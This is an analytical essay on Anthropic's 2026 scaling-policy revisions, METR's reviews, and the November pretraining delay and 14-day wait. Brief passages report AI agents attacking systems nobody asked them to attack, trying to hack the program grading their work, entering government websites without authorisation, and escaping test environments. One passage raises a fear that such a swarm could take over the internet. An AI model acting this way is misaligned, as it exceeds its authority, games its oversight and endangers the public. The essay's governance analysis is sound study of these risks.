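Because Mythos Preview was so good at hacking, Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic might seem to have written its clause on being in the lead for this kind of case. The clause requires a delay if the company has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

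But the clause did not apply, because a model counts as highly capable only if it transforms AI research, regardless of its hacking ability. Anthropic did not place Mythos Preview or any later model over the threshold during these months. At the start of November, it still said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

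Anthropic therefore did not need to establish how close its competitors were. By August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model might reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which suggests that any lead Anthropic had in hacking was short.

Karnofsky could fairly cite Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview as a case of a company acting carefully without a rule to force it. The restriction also required much less sacrifice than a pause would have, since Anthropic kept developing stronger models and gave some outsiders access to Mythos Preview.

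The old pledge would not have required a delay over cyberattacks either. Anthropic had been assessing them under the old policy but had never set a formal threshold, so version 3.0 did not remove a protection in this area.

The same is true of the unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2 in its August report. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Model 2, but Axios reports that the company was not slowing development more broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be too specialised or too dangerous to sell, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up others. None of this shows that the policy kept the model off the market.

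The old policy would have made more difference on AI research. It required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold when in doubt, and for AI research that meant having security against state hackers. METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that they were comfortably below it. Anthropic might then have had to pause or invoke the escape clause.

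This comparison is inexact because version 2.2 measured acceleration differently. If it is roughly right, Karnofsky and his colleagues were not exaggerating how close the problem was when they expected to reach the highest thresholds within two years. But critics could then also say that Anthropic removed its pledge about five months before the pledge would have constrained the company.

### Anthropic's ruling in November

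On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but was uncertain.

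Both statements can be true, because the pace of progress across several models can meet the threshold. But the policy's duties apply to highly capable models, defined as models that cross the threshold. It is unclear what happens when a company's rate of progress crosses the threshold but no single model does. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

The clause on being in the lead also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic may have met that half of the test if the future models behind its ruling are imminent, but Zinner notes that it did not say which models it meant or when it expected them. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. If it is unsure, it has no duty to delay, so a company that wanted to keep going would have little reason to look hard for that evidence.

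So even a ruling that the threshold has been met does not by itself stop anything. It commits Anthropic to the work in its own plan for this threshold, such as logging all critical AI development and searching the logs with AI, and it brings compulsory outside review closer.

### Transparency in place of a pause

When it dropped the pause, Anthropic said the rewrite would "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Williams and Freund thought that the Risk Reports would help make up for the loss of the pause and that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

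The new rules worked in some respects. People outside Anthropic learned that it had a stronger model it did not plan to sell, that its bioweapon filters had been off for some of its contractors, and that it considered its models riskier than it had six months before. METR was able to publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold. Anthropic would not have arranged all of this if it had only wanted to look safe.

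But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers cannot check how it reached those conclusions. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on for its November ruling.

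Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a good reason, but it leaves a lasting problem. To judge the danger, the public most needs evidence that a company has found a way to make AI progress much faster, which is also the information a competitor would most like to have. Anthropic can therefore safely publish less as it gets closer to the threshold.

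Another difficulty is that the public gets this information late. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the research section appeared nearly four months after that date. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Zinner found that on 2 November Anthropic had also added to its prospectus an admission that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, a failure that would delay any public warning.

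It was also odd, for a policy built on openness, that Anthropic announced its ruling in a prospectus, a legal document for potential investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, although Anthropic said that further reports would follow.

The Trust had been able to request an outside review since April, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not requested one. METR's reviews depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part, and in February they did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

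Nobody has yet seen how the new policy works when the risk is high. Williams and Freund expected a weaker reaction if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and released a model anyway than if it paused. From February to October, Anthropic never reported a risk above low, so the public, the board and the Trust never had to respond to such a report.

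## From June to November 2026: calls for a joint slowdown and a delay taken alone

Starting in June 2026, Anthropic's leaders asked for a slowdown that would bind every developer. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its competitors, nine months after Kaplan said that stopping alone would not help anyone. Its leaders never withdrew the February argument, and Amodei still called a pause undesirable on the day he announced the delay.

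### June: a shared brake and binding tests

In early June, Anthropic called on AI developers to set up a way to slow or pause development in case AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks. It also warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic had used the same reasoning in version 3.0.

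The same month, Amodei called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures, because nobody knew which dangers would appear or how to test for them. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had changed that by showing that AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release if it found the risks unacceptable.

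Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. The Decoder reports that the proposal would require developers of the largest models to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic's own policy required outside review much less often.

In a footnote, Amodei described what the Responsible Scaling Policy had taught Anthropic. He wrote that when a developer gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He said Anthropic had seen this several times but gave no examples, and the 95 percent looks like a figure of speech. His complaint is close to Karnofsky's about model weights. It is a good reason to revise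 a list of safeguards but a weak one for dropping the promise to stop until they are in place.

The June proposal would have let the government keep a dangerous model off the market but not stop a company from training one. Amodei went further in the autumn.

### September: a resignation and a plan for pacing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over concerns about AI safety. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for a global slowdown, according to the New York Times story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei gave reasons for the call other than Coxon's resignation.

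In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He was also alarmed by the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had had milder incidents, and he thought every leading company should act as though this one had happened to it.

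He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
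- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access, whatever other companies did, and asked governments to make its competitors do the same. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in Fortune's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The other steps depended on other people. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He added that this pacing did not mean halting training.

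Amodei also wrote that slowing AI down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Anthropic first promised to pause that same year, which is compatible with his view because the promise was meant for more dangerous models. But by this reasoning, the promise was about to become useful when Anthropic dropped it. Amodei now believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

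*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Musk was one of the people Karnofsky had least expected to want a slowdown. Praising an essay did not commit either man to anything, so their responses are only weak evidence against Karnofsky's view of the competition.

Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the company in the lead. That suspicion is weaker in the case of the evaluators, because Anthropic accepted them without asking for anything in return.

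In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models before Anthropic did. The pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in one case by getting into government websites without authorisation. It was the second time OpenAI had held back training on its own, after a slowdown in August. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that on 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

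In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Anthropic's Roadmap also has a new goal of a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, but this commits the company only to publishing a proposal.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a framework for legislation and described what he called the "voluntary and unilateral actions" Anthropic had already taken towards it. They included three separate delays, which some news reports ran together:

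- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. This is the delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which pushed back some launches.
- It held off on full use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

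The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a pause in a release, though it also correctly reports that Anthropic had pushed back training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the delay to public release and employees' use. Anthropic could not have released the model because it had not begun training it. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) is accurate, but it is about the classifiers.

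The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. No incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

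This is very close to the old if-then rule. Anthropic identified a more dangerous kind of model, decided its safeguards were not good enough for it, and did not start training. The main difference is that Anthropic published the rule beforehand in 2023, while this time it set the standard internally and announced it after the delay had begun, in a paragraph that does not define it. According to Ortutay, Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company will also judge when it has done enough.

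Anthropic used the time for safety work. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal.

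In recent months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from teams that train and run its models. Nolan reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves may matter more than the six weeks, because those people will presumably still be doing safety work after training starts.

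A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The evaluators could also check, because Anthropic had given employee-like access to METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture by the end of November, according to Johnson. None of them had publicly confirmed the delay when Amodei announced it.

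### The 14-day wait

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

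The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement. A fixed wait slows a company down more as its progress gets faster. If a company finished a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers using the previous model for about a sixth of the time, and a 90-day wait would keep them a full generation behind. If better models arrived every 28 days, the 14-day wait would take up half of each cycle. However capable the models became, a chain of models that each helped to build the next could not complete a cycle in less than 14 days.

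The trial's effect depends largely on which models count as advancing the frontier, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. A company that improves its models in many small steps could say that no single step advances the frontier. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times story attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. That explanation is plausible, but it is the reporter's interpretation.

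Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how much the measures would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In the model from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that this wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

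For the pretraining delay, his model gives only two or three days, because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Improvements that researchers find in December can go into a model that starts training in January. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low.

If Lifland is even roughly right, the step that got the headlines slows AI far less than the one Anthropic calls an experiment. His estimate also casts some doubt on how much Anthropic sacrificed, because a company that keeps improving its methods may fall behind by much less than six weeks. However, Amodei said the delay was mainly for security and alignment, which Lifland's model does not measure. Better protection of the weights could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date.

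### Asking for a law like the old promise

Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and audit the companies, and every leading company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Lotz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further. It should also let the government block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, powers his June proposal lacked.

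He considers two ways of slowing frontier AI development. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

Amodei still thinks that the threat of having to stop makes companies do safety work, as METR argued in 2023 in support of responsible scaling policies, but he now wants the government to make the threat. This fits Anthropic's February position that rules must bind everyone. It is harder to reconcile with the complaint that thresholds are too unclear to act on, because a regulator would face the same ambiguous test results as Anthropic did, and more resistance from the companies it regulates.

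Lifland thinks that, given the current science of risk assessment, the government will have to make contested judgements about which models to block. He still supports giving it the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he thinks limits on computing power are more promising for now.

### Which steps bind Anthropic?

Anthropic took some of these steps once, without promising anything about the next model. Others are standing unilateral commitments, which keep applying whatever competitors do. The rest take effect only if competitors or governments also act.

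| Step | Month in 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if clearly in the lead, or if all relevant competitors are safe | February | Depends on others |
| A way for developers to slow or pause | June | Depends on others |
| Compulsory tests, with government power to block releases | June | Depends on legislation |
| Embedded outside evaluators | September | Standing unilateral commitment |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress | September | Depends on others |
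| Publish a framework on pace by 15 January 2027 | October | Unilateral goal, met by one document |
| Start pretraining in January instead of November | November | One-off unilateral act |
| Hold releases until the misuse classifiers improve | Announced in November | One-off unilateral act |
| Limit internal use of one model | Announced in November | One-off unilateral act |
| Move more than 100 further staff to safety work | November | One-off unilateral act with lasting effects |
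| Wait 14 days before a new model helps build its successor | November | Standing unilateral commitment, on trial |
| Wait 60 to 90 days by law | November | Depends on legislation |

Only the evaluators and the 14-day wait will bind Anthropic regardless of what others do. Neither would stop it from training a model with inadequate safeguards, because the evaluators check and report, and the wait ends after two weeks whatever they find. The 2023 pledge was a standing commitment that covered that case, and Anthropic has not replaced it.

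Amodei describes the November actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". If Anthropic published the standard it applied to its next model and promised to apply it to later ones, it would restore a good part of what it dropped in February.

### How competitors and investors reacted

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Deutscher reports that they wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the shared limits they proposed would restrict how far AI surpasses people. Like Amodei, they did not want development to stop, and they called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

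OpenAI is very unlikely to have decided all this in an afternoon, so its step is weak evidence that Anthropic's delay influenced anyone. Both companies were probably reacting to the same events and political pressure. Still, Anthropic's closest American competitor was holding back at about the same time, so Anthropic risked less by delaying than it would have if everyone else had carried on.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, Nolan reports, and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to Ortutay. The week before, they had dipped below their initial offering price of $83.

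The rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and some buyers may have taken this as a sign of how powerful its models were. Investors may also have cared more about the essay's other contents, or expected six weeks to make little difference to revenue. Still, a jump of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market punishes any company that slows down. It is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause of several years.

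### The case that flexibility worked

No published Anthropic rule clearly required the November delay. The company's ruling on automated research could in principle have triggered its duty to delay when in the lead, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Karnofsky's view is that a lone pause could one day be right, but that nobody can specify the conditions years ahead. Someone who accepts that view will see the voluntary delay as flexibility working as intended.

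Conditions had changed since February, when Anthropic blamed a hostile political climate for its decision to drop unilateral safety commitments. Over the summer, several companies found that their models had escaped from test environments, and the heads of competing companies then endorsed a slowdown. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, also recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. A company that paused in February might have looked alarmist, as Karnofsky predicted, but people took Anthropic seriously when it chose a short delay in November to address particular weaknesses.

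Flexibility also let Anthropic act early. It could decide that its security was inadequate without first proving that the next model would cross a threshold or waiting for an incident.

But the old policy would also have allowed all of this, since Anthropic was always free to delay a model for its own reasons. In February it gained the freedom to continue when the old rule would have required it to stop, and the November delay does not test how well it uses that freedom. A real test would be a case in which stopping was expensive, competitors were pulling ahead and the evidence was unclear.

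Outside pressure may also have contributed to the delay. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, Nolan reports. If such pressure helped, people who want another delay will have to keep it up, which a standing commitment is supposed to make unnecessary.

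Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's judgement is reliable enough for this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic took a long, costly pause. The delay lasted six weeks, and the share price rose by nearly a sixth on the first day it was publicised, so it hardly meets that condition.

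### The case that stopping alone can help

The delay is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that stopping training would not help anyone. In November Anthropic unilaterally stopped one kind of training, and Amodei said this gave it time to protect the weights and work on alignment. These benefits do not depend on what anyone else does. Better protection makes Anthropic's weights harder to steal even if every competitor's are poorly protected, and a better aligned Claude is less likely to cause an accident.

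Kaplan could answer that he was talking about stopping, not about starting six weeks late. Amodei made the same distinction and still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely.

The distinction is fair, but Anthropic used the February argument to remove a duty to pause for any length of time. If a six-week delay can be worthwhile, the argument supports limiting the length of the promised pause rather than dropping the promise altogether.

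Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's position with rough odds. He thinks stopping alone is a bad bet if a good outcome is 80 percent likely when Anthropic builds very powerful AI first and 60 percent likely when another company does. The same odds can also be used to assess a short delay. Suppose Anthropic has a 40 percent chance of being first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 68 percent. If a delay cuts Anthropic's chance of being first to 35 percent, it would have to raise the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic is first from 80 to about 83 percent to keep the overall chance at 68 percent.

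Nobody knows whether six weeks of security and alignment work can achieve that, but the idea is not absurd. The required improvement is also smaller if competitors slow down at the same time, as OpenAI apparently did, because Anthropic then loses less of its lead. With these numbers, a permanent stop would lower the overall chance to 60 percent. Someone can therefore accept Dearnaley's odds and reject a permanent stop, but still favour a short one.

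In arguing for a race to the top, Amodei also assumes that a company acting alone can change what others do. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this works for hiring, it might work for delaying a model too. Johnson sees the delay as partly an attempt to nudge other companies towards a larger halt.

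Amodei thinks the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead. This is a strong reply to the claim that Anthropic would lose its influence if it paused, although nobody has measured how quickly a company's influence declines as it falls behind.

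Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei's case for continuing depends on this claim. Mowshowitz agrees with him on several policies, including keeping companies liable for harm even when they comply with new laws.

Lifland wants a much longer stop. He thinks it would take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Anthropic warned in June that slowing alone could backfire, but that warning does not really address a pause used as an opening offer.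 The pause would still have to come from a government to have much influence on Beijing, and Anthropic could only ask for it.

Amodei did allow for Anthropic stopping alone. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise applies even if competitors continue, so there would be no reason to make it if stopping alone could never help. Amodei could reply that a company with no safe way to build AI has no good example to set, so continuing would only add to the danger. But Anthropic would then be stopping because of the risk from its own models, whatever others did, which is how it justified the pledge in 2023.
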